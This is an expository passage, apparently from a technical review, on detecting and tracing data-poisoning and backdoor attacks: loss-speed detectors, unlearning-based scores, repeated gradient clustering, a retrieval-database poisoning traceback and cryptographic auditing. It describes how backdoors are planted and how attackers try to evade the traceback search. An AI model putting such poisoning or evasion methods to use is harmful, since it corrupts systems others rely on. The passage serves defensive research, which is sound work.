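For a confident attack, 1 − *p* nearly equals the loss (0.086 at a loss of 0.09). Unlearning poison therefore raises the loss at first in proportion to its current value and to the feature overlap, so the growth is roughly exponential. Going from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes about as much unlearning as going from 0.001 to 0.1. A very confident backdoor's loss rises slowly at first in absolute terms, so an investigator who stops too early may miss it, even though its loss eventually rises the most under the mixture model. *Better Supervisory Signals* notes more generally that an update changes a prediction less when the model is already nearly certain.

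The slow start affects every supplier's score because it comes from the attack event's own gradient, not from the poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures have large no-knowledge gradients, since a model that is certain of an answer is as far as it can be from ignorance. Their ordinary training gradients, however, can be small. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that poisoned examples can reinforce one another until each has a very low training loss. Scores based on the size of ordinary gradients then underrate them.

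Unlearning an innocent group can lower the loss if the group contains clean pictures from other classes. When the network becomes less sure about stop signs in general, it also gives "stop" a lower probability on the sign with the yellow square, and some of that probability moves to "speed limit". The effect per picture is small for a confident attack, because the model's probabilities for all the other classes add up to only 1 − *p*.

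Clean pictures from the target class are a problem for the investigator because they have the same bracket as poison and differ from it only in feature overlap. In an invented example, the model assigns 90% probability to "speed limit" and 9% to "stop" on an attack event, with the last 1% spread evenly over eight other classes. The overlap with the attack event is 1 for poisoned pictures, 0.6 for clean stop signs, 0.3 for clean speed-limit signs and 0.2 for all other pictures. Supplier one has 500 clean pictures of each class and 500 poisoned ones. Supplier two has the same clean pictures and no poison. Supplier three also has no poison, but half of its 5,000 pictures show speed-limit signs and none show stop signs. The table gives the change in the loss as a multiple of η.

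| Supplier | From poison | From clean speed-limit signs | From clean stop signs | From other pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (guilty) | +50 | +15 | −27 | −1 | +37 |
| Two (honest) | 0 | +15 | −27 | −1 | −13 |
| Three (honest) | 0 | +75 | 0 | −1 | +74 |

Supplier three gets the highest score because it specialises in the class that the attacker chose. The experiments by Rose and colleagues would barely show this problem because every contributor had a nearly equal mix of classes, but real suppliers may well specialise. Before accusing a supplier, an investigator could unlearn the same number of speed-limit signs from suppliers with low scores and check whether the loss rises as much.

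## Whether poisoned examples are learned and forgotten at a different speed

The unlearning score measures how much the loss on the attack event changes while a model unlearns a group of data. Each training example also has its own loss, measured against its label, which falls as the model learns the example and rises if the model later forgets it. Several defences look for poisoned examples by how quickly this loss changes, and they need no attack event.

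The two speeds have different causes. With plain gradient descent and small steps, one training update changes the loss on example *i* by approximately

−η ∑ *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the ordinary loss on example *i*, η is the step size and the sum runs over all the examples *j* in the update, including *i* itself. This is the same approximation that gave the starting rate of the attack loss, but the attack event no longer appears in it. An example's loss falls fast if its gradient is large, or if many other examples move the parameters in the same direction. Pictures that share a yellow square and a wrong label do this for one another. So do two hundred copies of one clean photograph.

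### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 once for each of nine backdoor attacks, with 10% of the pictures poisoned. In every case the average loss on the poisoned pictures fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. The more often an attack succeeded, the faster the loss on its poisoned pictures fell. They attribute the difference in speed to the trigger giving the model one simple rule to learn, while clean pictures include many hard cases. They also argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn succeeds less often or needs more poisoned data.

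Picking out the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs works badly, though. Poisoned pictures have a lower loss on average, but some still have a high loss, and attacks such as Trojan can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. After about 20 epochs, many clean pictures have a low loss too.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the training itself. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the model minimises

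sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

When an example's loss is above 0.5, the method trains on it as usual. When the loss is below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps most clean examples near the threshold, where the model gives their label a probability of about 61%, but the loss on poisoned examples drops fast enough to get past it. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss (500 pictures on CIFAR-10). For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the other examples and maximises the loss on the isolated ones. Maximising the loss has no end point, unlike training towards the no-knowledge label.

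Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate (the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label) from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The hardest attack still succeeded 30% of the time.

Unlearning can weaken an attack even when the isolated pictures are a tiny part of the poison. When Li and colleagues poisoned half of the training set, the 500 isolated pictures included at most 2% of the poisoned ones. Unlearning them still cut the success of BadNets from 100% to 5% and of Trojan to 16%. The mixture model would predict almost no effect from unlearning so small a share. The result fits Rose and colleagues' observation that unlearning one contributor's poison also counteracts the copies that others supplied.

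Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 1% of the data even if nobody has poisoned anything. On clean CIFAR-10 this lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, a small loss for a defence. But an investigator who treated the isolated pictures as evidence of poisoning would make 500 false accusations.

### When poison is slow to learn

For *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded training losses for three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 at several poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most cases the model fitted the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. The gap grew with the poisoning rate and the trigger strength.

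BadNets was the exception, because the loss on its poisoned pictures fell more slowly than on clean ones, although the finished model had learned the backdoor well. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, the random cropping and shifting of pictures during training, slowed the learning because it can damage or cut off a small patch in the corner. Li and colleagues switched off augmentation for their attacks, which may be why BadNets looked fast in their experiments. If so, a routine training setting can reverse the order in which a model learns clean and poisoned pictures.

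Results can change abruptly with the amount of poison. *BackdoorBench* also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning against a clean-label backdoor, and all 500 isolated pictures were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%, but none were at 5%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures per class and a clean-label attack alters only pictures of the target class, so at 10% the attacker had altered the whole class and left no clean picture of it to isolate by mistake. That probably made the 10% case unusually easy, though Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger gap in loss at the higher rate.

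Their gradient measurements help explain the pattern. For one of the attacks, which blends a faint image into the whole picture, the gradients of poisoned pictures were larger than those of clean pictures and more closely aligned with one another at every poisoning rate tested. Both properties speed up learning, according to the formula above. But at a rate of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains only 50 poisoned pictures, so their combined effect on the parameters is weak however closely their gradients align.

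### Why a backdoor can outlast the model's ordinary knowledge

A backdoored model can forget its backdoor more slowly than it forgets how to classify clean pictures. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) relabelled up to 2,000 clean pictures, giving each the label of the next class along, and fine-tuned a backdoored model on them at a learning rate of 0.0001. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped by about 50 percentage points, while the attack success rate stayed almost the same. This held for twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and they saw the same pattern on two other datasets and with a second network architecture.

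The two findings are compatible because the models unlearn different data. In Anti-Backdoor Learning, the isolated pictures carry the trigger, so raising their loss acts directly on the link between trigger and target class. BaDExpert fine-tunes on pictures without the trigger. This changes how the model uses the shapes and colours of ordinary objects, and affects the backdoor only to the extent that the backdoor relies on the same features. How fast a model forgets a backdoor therefore depends on which data the investigator makes it unlearn.

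*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It analyses a linear model with two classes, where each class and the trigger have separate blocks of features. Features in real networks are not separated this neatly. Xie and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, in this setting, clean examples can be forgotten faster than poisoned ones. Mislabelled clean examples mostly change the weights on the class features and leave the weights on the trigger largely unchanged.

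The BaDExpert experiment is close to a test of an innocent supplier in tracing. Xie and colleagues also tried a label that gives equal weight to every class except the correct one, which is almost the no-knowledge label, and the backdoor survived that too. Shan and colleagues' procedure should preserve the backdoor even better when the supplier is innocent, because its fine-tuning keeps training on all the poison. So the loss on the attack event should stay low even if the model becomes much less accurate on ordinary pictures.

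This depends on the learning rate. At 0.001, ten times higher, both clean accuracy and attack success fell to about zero. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why SEAM, an earlier defence that also fine-tunes on mislabelled clean pictures, had erased both together. An investigator who unlearns too aggressively could likewise see the attack loss rise when unlearning an innocent supplier's data. Rose and colleagues also used 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, but a learning rate that is low enough for one network and optimiser may be too high for another.

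Xie and colleagues built BaDExpert to recognise triggered inputs while a model is in use. It compares the original model's outputs with those of the damaged copy. An input on which the two agree is suspicious, because the copy has kept little besides the backdoor. An investigator might use this check to decide whether an attack involved a trigger, but it would not help find the supplier, because it does not use the poisoned training data.

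### Counting how often a model forgets an example

Loss curves average over many examples. Toneva and colleagues introduced a finer measure for ordinary training, which counts forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies a training example correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next.

*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) counted how often poisoned examples were forgotten during training and found that about 62% never were. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) made the same count for models that detect defects in code, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. No poisoned example was forgotten more than twice, whichever type of trigger the attack used.

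A filter that used these low counts to remove every example the model learns once and never forgets would miss the most influential poisoned examples. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found on CIFAR-10 that forgettable poisoned examples contribute more to the backdoor than stable ones, and the 2023 study reached the same conclusion by removing examples in different orders. The counts in the 2023 study also cover only poisoned examples, so they don't show how many clean examples would look just as stable.

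*BackdoorBench* (2024) compares how often models forget poisoned and clean examples. The January 2024 version stated that a model hardly ever forgets a poisoned example once it has memorised it. The July revision limits this claim, reporting that poisoned examples were forgotten less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were both high enough. When either was low, poisoned examples were forgotten more often than clean ones.

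Models also forget examples that stop appearing in training, even without unlearning. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) describes a speech-recognition model trained 20 times on each of a set of inserted phrases. The researchers removed the phrases after 50,000 training steps. Within another 10,000 steps, the model's preference for these phrases over similar unseen ones had weakened considerably, and 40,000 steps after that it was barely above the level for phrases the model had never been trained on. This forgetting took far longer than the roughly 3,900 updates Rose and colleagues spent on each contributor for CIFAR-10. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference suggests why tracing methods relabel the suspect data instead of leaving them out of a short fine-tuning run.

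### Newer detectors and their false flags

Later methods are meant to make the difference in speed more reliable. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three methods that build on Anti-Backdoor Learning, including one that isolates suspicious examples in stages to reduce false positives.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, report how many clean examples such a method flags. Their method, HARVEY, trains a model to learn the backdoor and little else. HARVEY first trains a model on all the data for 20 epochs and keeps the half of the examples with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poison. It then trains a new model to learn this half and unlearn the other, uses the new model's losses to split the data more accurately, and repeats the process for several rounds. An example counts as poisoned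 if the model still gives its label a probability above 50%. This test also flags most clean images of the attacker's target class, so HARVEY uses a model from the first round to remove these from the flagged set.

On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate and a standard network, ResNet18, HARVEY found at least 99.8% of the poisoned pictures for every attack tested but one, and 98.5% for that one. Precision was much lower, between 56% and 75%. For BadNets, a precision of 56% means that HARVEY flagged almost 4,000 clean pictures along with 5,000 poisoned ones. The model trained on the remaining pictures had an accuracy of 93.3%, against 93.8% without any defence, and the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. This is an excellent result for a defence. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the average precision was above 90%.

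The false flags matter more when someone has to name a supplier. Suppose one of ten equal suppliers had poisoned all its 5,000 pictures. If the clean flagged pictures were spread evenly, each honest supplier would have about 440, and the guilty one would still stand out. But if they are mostly pictures of the target class, any supplier that specialises in that class will have more than its share, for the same reason that the attack loss rose for the honest supplier of speed-limit signs.

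Zhao and Wressnegger also retested Anti-Backdoor Learning. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate to 11%, but one attack that slightly warps the whole picture still worked 56% of the time. On the dataset with 200 classes, the attack that blends in a faint image still worked 99.99% of the time.

Whether loss separates poisoned examples from clean ones also depends on how much of the network is trained. Many companies take a network that someone else has trained and adjust only its last layers. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested confusion training, which adds mislabelled clean pictures during training so that the model can fit little except the poison. Poisoned and clean examples separated clearly when the whole network was trained. When only the three-layer classification head was trained, the examples with the lowest loss included many clean ones, so loss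 could no longer be used to distinguish the two groups.

### From fast examples to the attack event

The table lists what we would expect from five kinds of training data in the road-sign case if the attack event is the stop sign with the yellow square.

| Training data | Own loss during training | Loss on the attack event after unlearning them |
|---|---|---|
| Many pictures with the yellow square | falls fast | rises |
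| A handful of pictures with the yellow square | may fall slowly | rises if they caused the error |
| Many pictures with another attacker's trigger and target class | falls fast | changes little |
| 200 copies of one clean photograph | falls fast | changes little |
| Varied clean pictures from other classes | falls slowly | changes little or falls slightly |

Speed doesn't distinguish the pictures with yellow squares from the other attacker's pictures or the duplicates. If two suppliers had each planted a backdoor, a detector based on speed could flag both, and the company would have good reason to drop both. But only one of them caused the car to drive through the junction, and the learning curves don't connect either supplier to that photograph.

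Poisoned examples are harder to pick out by speed when the attack has no trigger. A Bullseye Polytope attack uses about five poisoned pictures, which is a tenth of the data share at which *BackdoorBench* found the poisoned examples' combined updates too weak to dominate training. The pictures also share no pattern that the model could learn as a shortcut. Shan and colleagues could still trace the attack because they measured the effect on the one input that the attacker had chosen.

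An investigator can use how quickly the model learns or forgets examples to choose which ones to test first. They can then group the flagged pictures by supplier, have the model unlearn each group, and measure the loss on the attack event to see which groups the wrong answer depended on.

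## Finding poisoned examples by repeated clustering and removal

The engineers with the faulty road-sign model can test their ten suppliers one at a time because they know which pictures came from whom. If an intruder planted pictures in all ten deliveries, that grouping is useless, and the engineers have to find the poisoned pictures themselves. Shan and colleagues built a search for this purpose:

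1. Every training example starts as a suspect. For each one, the investigator computes the gradient towards the no-knowledge label in the model's last layer.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the suspects into two clusters, so that examples with similar gradients end up together.
3. The investigator unlearns each cluster from a fresh copy of the original model and measures the loss on the attack event.
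4. If unlearning a cluster does not raise the loss, the investigator clears it.
5. The remaining suspects go back to step 2. When the investigator can clear neither cluster, the search ends and everything still under suspicion counts as poison.

Cleared examples are no longer suspects, but they stay in the training data for every later test.

### Sorting examples by their gradients

The clustering has to separate poisoned examples from clean ones before anyone knows which are which. Shan and colleagues expect forgetting to move the model in a different direction for each kind. Forgetting poisoned examples should move it to a state where the attack fails, while forgetting clean examples should move it back towards its random initial state.

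The last layer of a typical classifier has one weight for each pair of a feature *k* and a class *c*. The gradient for that weight is

(*q*(*c*) − 1/*C*) × φ(*k*),

where *q*(*c*) is the model's probability for the class, *C* is the number of classes and φ(*k*) is the value of the feature in the picture. Two pictures therefore have similar gradients if the model gives them the same answer and computes similar features from them. The backdoored model answers "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square, so that picture's gradient is far from those of clean stop signs. Clean speed-limit signs get the same answer as the poison, and only their features set them apart.

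Neither the example's label nor the attack event appears in the formula. A company could compute all the gradients once, before any attack event occurs.

For models with a large last layer, Shan and colleagues use a random 1% of its weights. Keeping 0.1% or 5% instead changed precision by at most 0.2 percentage points and recall by 0.1. They then run k-means, which places two centres among the examples, then repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples. They use the mini-batch version, which works on small batches, so several machines can share the work.

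How well this separates the data depends on the attack. On a normalised scale, Trojan's poisoned pictures lay on average 0.69 from the centre of the clean data and 0.09 from the centre of the poisoned data. For the physical backdoor, the distances were 0.62 and 0.39, so the poisoned pictures were much more scattered. Bullseye Polytope's poisoned pictures lie in the gaps between clusters of clean ones, because a clean-label attack moves its pictures only slightly away from ordinary members of their class.

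### Why the search tests groups

Poisoned pictures work as a group, so a single one rarely matters. Under the mixture model, unlearning one of the 5,000 poisoned pictures in BadNets on CIFAR-10 would lower a 99.9% probability of the attacker's answer by less than 0.02 percentage points. The randomness of training can easily hide a change that small.

Working with clusters also makes the test easier, because the investigator only has to decide whether a cluster can be cleared, not estimate how much each example contributed.

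Shan and colleagues compared their search with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a single training example had been absent. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, influence functions reached less than 69% precision and recall. On ImageNet, they stopped the computation when it was still unfinished after 15 days on four graphics cards. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect, but they also cite earlier work that found influence functions unreliable on deep networks in general. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

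The group effect is weaker when there are few poisoned examples. Bullseye Polytope uses about five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, so each one is roughly a fifth of the attack.

### Accuracy on nine tasks

The evaluation covers nine combinations of an attack and a dataset. The five datasets range from 762 photographs of volunteers' faces to the 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people in VGGFace. For each combination, Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 successful attack events, 100 from each of ten versions of the attack. All the models date from 2022 or earlier.

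| Attack and data | Poisoned share | Precision | Recall | Minutes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 | 3.2 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 | 3.4 |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 | 3.1 |
| Physical backdoor, volunteers' faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 | 4.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 | 10.7 |
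| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 | not reported |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 | not reported |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 | not reported |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 | not reported |

The lowest precision is 98.4% and the lowest recall 96.8%, both for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues report that recall with a margin of 0.2 percentage points, which they describe as a standard deviation over attack events, but it is almost certainly too small to be one. Missing one of about five poisoned pictures lowers an investigation's recall by 20 points, and an average of 96.8% means roughly one missed picture in every six investigations. The margin fits the uncertainty of the average over 1,000 events, so an investigator can't use it to judge how reliable a single trace is.

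Shan and colleagues tested all the dirty-label backdoors with 10% poison by default, which makes the attacker's pictures form a large cluster that k-means can find easily. Li and colleagues reported that attacks such as Trojan can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. The high accuracy on Bullseye Polytope suggests that the search can also work with small amounts of poison, but Shan and colleagues did not report results for BadNets or Trojan with so few poisoned pictures.

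### Rounds and running time

BadNets on CIFAR-10 took 3.2 rounds on average and Bullseye Polytope took 10.7. With two tests per round, that is about six unlearning runs for BadNets and 21 for Bullseye Polytope.

Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to less distinct clusters in the clean-label attack, but the amount of poison may explain most of it. A search that discarded exactly half of the suspects in each round would need 3.3 rounds to narrow the training set to 10% of its size, and 13.3 rounds to reach 0.01%. K-means does not split the data into equal halves, but the measured figures are close to these for every attack with a reported number of rounds. The physical backdoor, also at 10% poison, needed 4.0 rounds, and its scattered poison may well have added work.

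The running times are for a single Nvidia Titan X, a graphics card that was already several years old. Trojan on VGGFace was the slowest task at 209 minutes, which five machines cut to about 50. Clustering took 83% of the time, leaving about 36 minutes for everything else. If the search ran six unlearning tests in those 36 minutes, each test took at most six minutes. One pass over 2.6 million photographs in that time would require processing more than 7,000 a second, far more than the card could handle with the network used. The fine-tuning presumably used only part of the data. Shan and colleagues do not give the number of updates, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to guess it.

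### The examples that the search misses

Recall was lowest for the attacks whose poison works least reliably. Shan and colleagues suspected that the search misses mainly pictures that contribute little to the attack. They checked this on the physical backdoor by removing the pictures the search had missed and running the attack again. Its success fell by 0.08% on average, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned pictures at random.

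The sets of missed photographs were very small. If 10% of the 762 photographs are poisoned, a recall of 97.1% means each trace missed about two. The comparison still supports the explanation, because the missed photographs mattered less than a tenth as much as random ones.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In Bullseye Polytope, the perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may change each pixel. A larger budget makes the poisoned pictures more effective and also easier to trace.

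| Perturbation budget | 0.01 | 0.03 (default) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 29.2% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Precision | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Recall | 94.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

A company that wants to retrain its model can safely miss poisoned pictures that have almost no effect. Those pictures could still matter as evidence, because if one supplier provided only ineffective poison, the search might flag nothing from that supplier.

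### Comparison with defences

An investigator might run an existing defence after the attack, and Shan and colleagues adapted four for this purpose. Spectral signatures flag examples whose internal features are statistical outliers. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the model, and the adapted version then searches the training data for pictures that activate the network in a similar way. Deep k-NN and a filter based on the L2 norm detect anomalies in feature space and are meant for attacks without a trigger.

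Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Attack and data | Repeated clustering | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% / 98.9% | 98.7% / 96.6% | 95.3% / 92.4% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1% / 99.1% | 91.1% / 97.2% | 96.0% / 93.7% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8% / 99.9% | 94.8% / 97.4% | 93.1% / 89.8% |
| Physical backdoor, volunteers' faces | 99.5% / 97.1% | 0% / 0% | 43.2% / 67.4% |
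| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 99.2% / 98.2% | 0% / 0% | 2.1% / 15.1% |

On BadNets with CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse comes within about two points of the new search, so an investigator who knew the attack was this simple would gain little from unlearning. But the investigator does not know that in advance, and Neural Cleanse found no trigger for the physical and malware backdoors.

Against Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, the two anomaly filters had a precision between 34% and 58% and a recall between 43% and 80%. Shan and colleagues compare this to random guessing. That seems too harsh if they scored the filters on the full training set, where Bullseye Polytope poisoned only one image in 10,000. Still, the filters flagged about as many clean images as poisoned ones, so they are of little use for accusing anyone.

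### Countermeasures against the search

Shan and colleagues then tested a stronger attacker, who can read all the training data, knows the model's architecture and training settings, and knows how the search computes its gradients. Most of the attacker's countermeasures try to disturb the clustering. The table shows the strongest version of each countermeasure at which the attack still had some success.

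| What the attacker tries to do | Attack | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make poison resemble clean data | Trojan | 99.5% → 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Make poison resemble clean data | Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 8.7% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Fill the gap between poison and clean data | Trojan | 99.8% → 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Fill the gap between poison and clean data | Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 13.1% | 94.3% | 96.6% |
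| Split the poison into two clusters | Trojan | 99.8% → 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

When the attacker disguised the poison, the attack lost most of its success, while precision and recall fell by less than four points. When the attacker disguised it further, the attack stopped working. The search groups examples by their effect on the model, and poison that has the same effect as clean data can't create a backdoor.

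Filling the gap lowered precision more, by 5.7 points for Trojan, although Shan and colleagues say the most effective countermeasure lowers it by less than 4%. This drop matters for accusations because it raises the share of flagged examples that are clean from 0.2% to 5.9%. The size of the dataset in this experiment is also unclear. Shan and colleagues describe 10,000 added examples as a quarter of the training data, but VGGFace has 2.6 million photographs.

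Splitting the poison was the only one of these countermeasures that left the attack almost intact, but it barely hindered the search because poisoned pictures with the same trigger and target kept ending up back in the same cluster.

In two further tests, the attacker tried to obscure which examples belong to the attack. The first used a trigger that works only on certain kinds of pictures, which makes poisoned and clean data hard to tell apart in the network's internal features. This lowered precision and recall by less than 4%. In the second, the attacker planted two triggers with the same target label and put both on the attack event. Precision and recall stayed above 98.4%.

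An attacker can also poison more of the training data. Shan and colleagues raised the poisoned share to as much as 50% and still measured precision above 95% and recall above 92% across the countermeasures and attacks.

These tests are stronger evidence about the clustering than about the unlearning test. An attacker can weaken the loss signal without targeting the clusters, as Rose and colleagues did with random labels.

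### Errors that poisoning did not cause

The first round also checks whether there was an attack, because the search rules out poisoning if it can clear neither half of the training set. Shan and colleagues tested this rule on 2,500 errors in total and found no false alarms. If the errors can be treated as independent, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.12%.

If the investigator can't clear either cluster in a later round, such as round four, the search concludes the opposite of what it would in the first round and treats all the remaining suspects as poison. A bad split, which puts some poison in each cluster, therefore makes the search miss the attack in the first round, but flag any remaining clean examples in a later one.

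### A test by other researchers

The results above all come from the group that built the search. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, compared it with their own method. They drew 20,431 images from CIFAR-10 so that some classes were much larger than others, put a trigger on 10% of the images, and made one of the larger classes the attacker's target.

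The search found all 2,000 poisoned pictures, but it also flagged about 3,500 clean ones (18.9% of the clean pictures), so its precision was roughly 37%. Shan and colleagues had measured a precision of 99.5% for BadNets on the balanced version of CIFAR-10.

The wrongly flagged examples are probably clean pictures of the target class. The model gives them the same label as the poison, so the clustering can easily group the two together, and unlearning the clean pictures can by itself raise the loss on the attack event. Two other methods that looked only at the attack event flagged 19.1% and 19.4% of the clean pictures, which suggests that all three made much the same mistake. Jia and colleagues avoid it by also measuring each example's influence on a second input that has the target label but no trigger. Clean pictures of the target class influence both inputs, while poison mainly influences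 the attack event. With a random image as the second input, their method flagged 0.8% of the clean pictures and missed 0.5% of the poison.

They also tested the search in federated learning, where clients train a shared model by sending updates to a server without handing over their data. For this comparison, they gave the search access to the clients' data. They accused any client with an above-average share of flagged examples. On CIFAR-10, with 20 guilty and 80 innocent clients, this identified all the guilty clients under three attacks, but it also accused 10 innocent clients under two of the attacks and 18 under the third.

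That rule is partly responsible. Shan and colleagues did not propose it, and it can flag a client that is only slightly above average. The experiments also used only one randomly chosen attack event per dataset, and the researchers had an interest in showing that their own method was better. But the weakness they found is plausible, and real training data are rarely as balanced as CIFAR-10.

### Searches without unlearning

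Later work keeps parts of the search but drops the unlearning. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies language models that look up texts in a database before answering. An attacker can poison the database without changing the model. The method, RAGForensics, starts with a question that received a wrong answer. It retrieves the most relevant texts, identifies the poisoned ones and retrieves again, until no poisoned texts remain among the top results. An investigator can then remove the poisoned texts from the database without changing the model's parameters, which avoids the problem of approximate forgetting.

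Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, cluster only once and skip the unlearning test. They split the training pictures of the class that the model wrongly chose into two clusters by their features, then flag the cluster whose centre is nearer to the attack event. This needs far less computation than repeated fine-tuning. They report 99% precision and 95% recall for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10.

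The evidence for this shortcut is weak. It was tested against one attack on one dataset, without running Shan and colleagues' search for comparison. The written explanation describes flagging the nearer cluster, but the printed algorithm flags the farther one. The tests also used training data that was 10% or 20% poisoned, compared with 0.01% in the earlier tests. If those percentages refer to the whole of CIFAR-10, even 10% is 5,000 pictures, as many as an entire class contains.

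The accuracy figures are odd too. Abomakhleb and colleagues' poisoned model classified only 36.7% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 98.2% after they removed the flagged pictures and retrained. Bullseye Polytope is supposed to change the answer for only one chosen input, and Shan and colleagues' models were still 93% accurate under the same attack. Whatever damaged the 2026 model so badly was probably much easier to find than an ordinary Bullseye Polytope attack.

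Without an unlearning test, the method also cannot conclude that both clusters are clean. If a clean model made an ordinary mistake, the method would still split the class into two clusters and flag one as poisoned.

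## From a score to an accused contributor

To search for individual poisoned examples, someone must be allowed to read the training data. Privacy law and commercial secrecy often prevent this when hospitals or banks train a model together. Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, set out to trace a model's errors to the responsible party under these conditions. Their method, Camel, tests and identifies whole contributors instead of individual examples.

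### Training on data that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several servers compute a result from data that none of them can read. Each contributor splits every number in its dataset into random-looking shares and sends one share to each server. A single share reveals nothing about the original number. For example, with three servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the number 7 could become 41, 88 and 78, which add up to 207, or 7 after wrapping around.

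The servers can calculate with the shares. If 5 is split into 60, 12 and 33, each server adds its two shares. The results are 1, 0 and 11, which add up to 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder, because the servers have to exchange messages. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications, so training on shares is very slow.

A semi-honest protocol protects the data against servers that follow the rules but try to learn from what they see. A maliciously secure protocol also protects it against servers that break the rules, but requires more computation and communication.

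Rose and colleagues give a privacy reason for naming contributors rather than examples. A published score for every example could help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They also find the repeated clustering used by Shan and colleagues a poor fit for this setting, because the servers would have to process the entire training set in every round to avoid leaking information, and they could not easily do that work in advance.

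### How Camel tests a contributor

1. After training, the servers make one copy of the model for each contributor. They unlearn that contributor's whole dataset from the copy, using the no-knowledge label, and keep the result.
2. When a client reports an attack event, the servers run its input through every model they have kept.
3. They accuse each contributor whose removal weakens the wrong answer beyond a threshold.

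As Rose and colleagues describe it, Camel's last step checks whether the error has been corrected. This check is easy to explain to an accused supplier, but it can miss strong evidence. If unlearning one supplier's data lowers the probability of "speed limit" from 99.9% to 60%, and unlearning any other supplier's data leaves it at 99.9%, the first supplier is clearly suspect, even though the model still answers "speed limit". With only two classes, the mixture model predicts that the probability of the attacker's answer never drops below 50%, so a correction depends on what the network has learned from clean data. In their experiments, Rose and colleagues instead use the loss as a score and apply a threshold to it.

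### What it costs

With *m* contributors and *e* epochs of unlearning, the preparation takes *m* × *e* passes over the training data. Each later query takes only *m* predictions.

Rose and colleagues measured the preparation time for CIFAR-10 on cloud machines with 36 virtual processors each. On a local network, the preparation takes 696 hours (29 days) under a semi-honest protocol and 2,734 hours (114 days) under a malicious one. They compare this to a full training run, and their own gradient-based method takes about half as long. The ten unlearning runs don't depend on one another, so ten sets of servers could finish in about 3 days under the semi-honest protocol or 11 days under the malicious one. But the company has to repeat the preparation whenever it retrains the model.

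A query is fast by comparison. Under the malicious protocol, it takes 27 seconds on a local network, as long as 12 ordinary predictions at 2.25 seconds each. On a simulated long-distance connection, it takes 73 minutes. A message and its reply take 160 times as long on that connection, and the query slows down by about the same factor, so the servers must spend nearly all of the 73 minutes waiting for one another.

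### Making sure the audit uses the original data

An audit fails if a guilty contributor can hand over a cleaned dataset when the investigation starts. *Holding Secrets Accountable*, by Lycklama and colleagues, describes a system called Arc that prevents this by connecting training, prediction and audit through cryptographic receipts.

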